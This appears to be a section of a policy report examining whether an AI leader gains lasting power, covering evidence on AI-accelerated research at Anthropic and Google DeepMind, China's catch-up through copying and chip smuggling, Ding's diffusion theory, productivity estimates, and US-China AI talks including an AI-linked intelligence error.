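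Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and he suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. But a bottleneck might become visible only once research speeds up further, for example if there aren't enough chips to run all the experiments.

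In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Another METR team (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of public models are also becoming harder to measure.

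In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind initially reported no significant speed-up, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

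*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 29 November 2026) covers an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains.

The two statements may be compatible. Kavukcuoglu may have had later models in mind, or AI may be doing much of the research while advances become harder to find, which would keep the overall pace steady. The October report deserves more weight until Google DeepMind publishes new figures, because it cited measurements, while the November interview gave one executive's judgement.

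An intelligence explosion requires each generation of AI to speed up work on the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If AI were confirmed to have doubled the speed of research but the effect stopped there, progress would continue at a higher but steady rate.

The first-mover claim also requires the leader to gain more speed than its rivals. If the leader's pace doubles while a follower three months behind keeps its old pace, the follower will be about seven and a half months behind after a year. METR's doubling is relative to the period before October 2025, so such a gap should have started to appear by now.

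No widening lead has appeared among public models. By Raschka's measure, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Chinese companies may have sped up as well, either with their own AI or by copying. Alternatively, Anthropic's extra progress may be mostly in models it has not released, or METR's estimate may be too high. Of these explanations, only unreleased progress would give much support to the first-mover claim.

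A series of assessments like METR's, at several companies and with fewer redactions, could settle whether AI's contribution is growing from one generation of models to the next after allowing for extra chips and staff. That growth cannot be measured from a single figure for one autumn.

### Is diffusion slow?

AI advances appear to spread quickly between laboratories. China was once up to five years behind in the most advanced AI and is now a few months behind, according to the German broadcaster DW.

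Sources disagree about how much of China's apparent progress in AI comes from copying. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint congressional report, concludes that much of it rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply Chinese developers with training data. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. But Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, also quotes analysts who think copying is only part of the explanation, since Chinese developers have learned to do more with fewer chips.

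In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through means such as chip smuggling, espionage and distillation. The distinction matters because a follower that depends on copying can stay close but will struggle to overtake. They want to know how the gap would change if American companies slowed down to work on safety. China would soon catch up if most of its progress is homegrown, but if most of it is derived from American models, Chinese progress would slow too.

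Chinese companies can't collect answers from models that American companies keep internal. If American companies release fewer of their best models, the gap between the two countries could widen even without an intelligence explosion, unless spies steal the models.

User feedback may be another advantage that rivals cannot gain by copying. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training continuously on what their users do. This resembles the loop in Sytsma's model in which wide deployment improves the technology.

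Chip controls have slowed China's access to hardware but not cut it off. CNAS (2025) found that smuggling had supplied China with advanced chips and eroded the American lead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with the company's chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, December 2026). DW links the controls to many Chinese companies' decision to focus on cheaper, open models. China has nearly caught up, but it might have done so sooner, or taken the lead, if it had been able to buy chips freely, so its progress does not show that the controls failed.

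AI is spreading through economies more slowly, and different countries lead. CFR cites a Microsoft estimate that 16.3 per cent of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1 per cent in the first half. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the leaders, while the United States, home to the best models, came 24th.

These figures count everyone who used AI at all, so someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as an engineer who uses AI at work. A European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms gives a better idea of how heavily firms use AI. In late 2025, only 7 per cent made significant use of it, while 33 per cent used it infrequently and 27 per cent did not use it. Firms most often gave a lack of skills as the reason.

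The House Homeland Security Committee finds that American businesses already use Chinese models widely because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American strategy of relying on the most advanced models may be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

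Both findings weaken the first-mover claim, because fast copying erodes the leader's technical advantage and slow adoption limits what the leader can do with it in the meantime. Evidence on copying could improve soon, because American companies are trying to block distillation. If they succeed and Chinese models stay about three months behind for another two generations, copying can't have been essential. If the lag doubles instead, the House committee will have been largely right.

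### Does AI capability turn into power?

Jeffrey Ding, the critic of Anthropic's scenarios, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country rises much more by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through its whole economy than by inventing it first.

Such technologies raise productivity in many industries, but usually only after decades, because firms have to redesign their work around them. According to Ding, how fast this happens depends heavily on how many ordinary engineers a country trains and how well its universities and businesses share knowledge. The country that adopts the technology most widely grows faster for a long time, and its larger economy supports its military and political power.

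Ding contrasts this with the older view that power comes from dominating new industries early and collecting the profits, which George Modelski and William Thompson set out in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996). He compares the two theories in three periods.

In the first industrial revolution, Britain had many mechanics who could put iron machinery to use in different trades, though its scientists were not clearly better than France's. In the second, Germany led the world in chemicals, including synthetic dyes, but the United States gained more because its manufacturers, helped by a large supply of mechanical engineers, spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. In the late twentieth century, Japan was ahead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many observers, like Herman Kahn before them, expected it to overtake the United States. Ding attributes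 its failure to do so partly to slower adoption of computers outside those industries and weaker training in software.

Three periods are a small sample, and each has other explanations. Japan's stock and property markets crashed in the early 1990s and its working-age population began to shrink, so it might have stagnated even with better software engineers. Military power can also grow without new technology spreading widely through the economy. A nuclear weapon works whether or not a country's factories are modern, and the Soviet Union became a superpower with a much less productive economy than America's.

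The most serious difficulty for Ding's theory is that AI might supply the skills needed to adopt it. An AI that does the work of an engineer might be able to redesign a factory, which electric motors could not do. In that case the skills shortage that European firms complain about would disappear, and adoption could take years instead of decades. Ding can reply that firms would still need reliable data, permission from regulators and managers willing to change. His theory probably holds for AI as firms use it now, but it is less informative about AI that could run the firm.

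In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), White House economists ask whether AI could cause a second divergence between economies if it proves as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. In the first, industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world after centuries in which most economies had grown at similar, slow rates. The economists leave the question open, call AI's future impact uncertain and concentrate on present measures of investment, performance and adoption, many of which double every few months. The paper also promotes the Trump administration's programme for "American AI dominance", so its choice of comparison is not neutral.

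A second Great Divergence would not necessarily make the first-mover claim true. The original one separated a group of industrial countries from everyone else. Britain industrialised first, but by 1900 two later adopters, the United States and Germany, each made more steel. In this respect the historical comparison supports Ding.

Estimates of AI's effect on growth vary widely. CFR cites a 2024 calculation by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. Anthropic estimated in late 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth, which would compound to about 20 per cent over ten years. The two measures of productivity differ, but not by enough to explain a thirtyfold gap. Acemoglu's figure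 also relied on estimates of what AI could do in 2024, and models have improved greatly since.

Official data had not settled the matter by the spring of 2026. Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in March that American productivity had been rising for four or five years, but that "we haven't really started to see the effects" of generative AI. He also warned that forecasters distrust periods of high productivity because statisticians often revise them away. The Dallas Federal Reserve found that employment in computer systems design and related services had fallen 5 per cent since late 2022, while total employment had grown about 2.5 per cent.

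Building data centres adds to output whether or not the AI they run makes anyone more productive, so this spending can make it harder to judge AI's effect on productivity from growth figures. American technology companies' planned investment for this year equals about 2 per cent of GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

Narrow AI capabilities may affect power before economic growth does. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. A government that alone knew of such weaknesses might be able to read other countries' messages without having to spread AI through its own economy. But the companies say the newer American standards are unaffected, so this advantage might last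 only until rivals adopt those standards.

Current evidence shows that AI is producing abilities that matter to states, but it does not yet show a change in their ranking. Sustained differences in growth would be the clearest sign of such a change. If the US economy grew three percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's, its share of world output would rise from 25 to about 28 per cent in five years. Economists could also check whether the gains go to the countries that use AI most. If the United States pulled ahead while staying 24th in adoption, that would count against Ding's theory.

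### Do rivals leave the leader alone?

In many scenarios, the country falling behind attacks data centres, threatens war or demands a pause. The United States and China have talked about AI, but so far neither is known to have accepted a limit on how capable it may become.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

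US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Either government could therefore deny the agreement later or interpret it to suit itself.

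An incident channel could help to prevent a war that starts from a misunderstanding, though not one that starts from the commitment problem.

A reported incident shows how such a misunderstanding could arise. On 18 September CNN reported, citing four anonymous sources, that US forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier in the year. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in the Straits Times, reports that the military prepared to intercept the ship after American intelligence indicated that it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. Officials reportedly called off the operation when they found that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo.

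*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), in The Intercept, adds from CNN's report that the analyst worked for US Special Operations Command and that the incident happened in the spring. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) places it during the war in the region. All three outlets rely on CNN, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. US Central Command did not immediately comment to AFP, and CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going.

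The least certain claim is that the error nearly caused a war. It comes from one of CNN's sources, who called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but China might have responded with a protest, a seizure of its own or force, and the published accounts do not show which was likely.

If the report is accurate, the danger came from people trusting a flawed tool, long before either country had AGI. This fits Sarah Kreps's warning about the uncertain period before AGI better than it fits the theory of preventive war, because China was not trying to stop the American AI programme and the United States was not afraid of falling behind.

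There is no public evidence that China has attacked an American data centre to slow down AI research. China has invested in its own chips and models, and its companies have allegedly copied American ones. Karl Mueller suggested that China might prefer this approach, and it is much cheaper and safer than sabotage.

But China's restraint so far is weak evidence about what it would do if it were losing badly. It is only months behind and can still copy American models, so it has little to gain from an attack. It might behave very differently if American companies kept their best models internal and blocked distillation, and the gap then grew to years. If an American company credibly announced an internal model far beyond anything available in China, Beijing could ask for access, propose a pause, step up its spying or threaten force. Its choice would be better evidence about this premise than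 any of the talks held in 2026.
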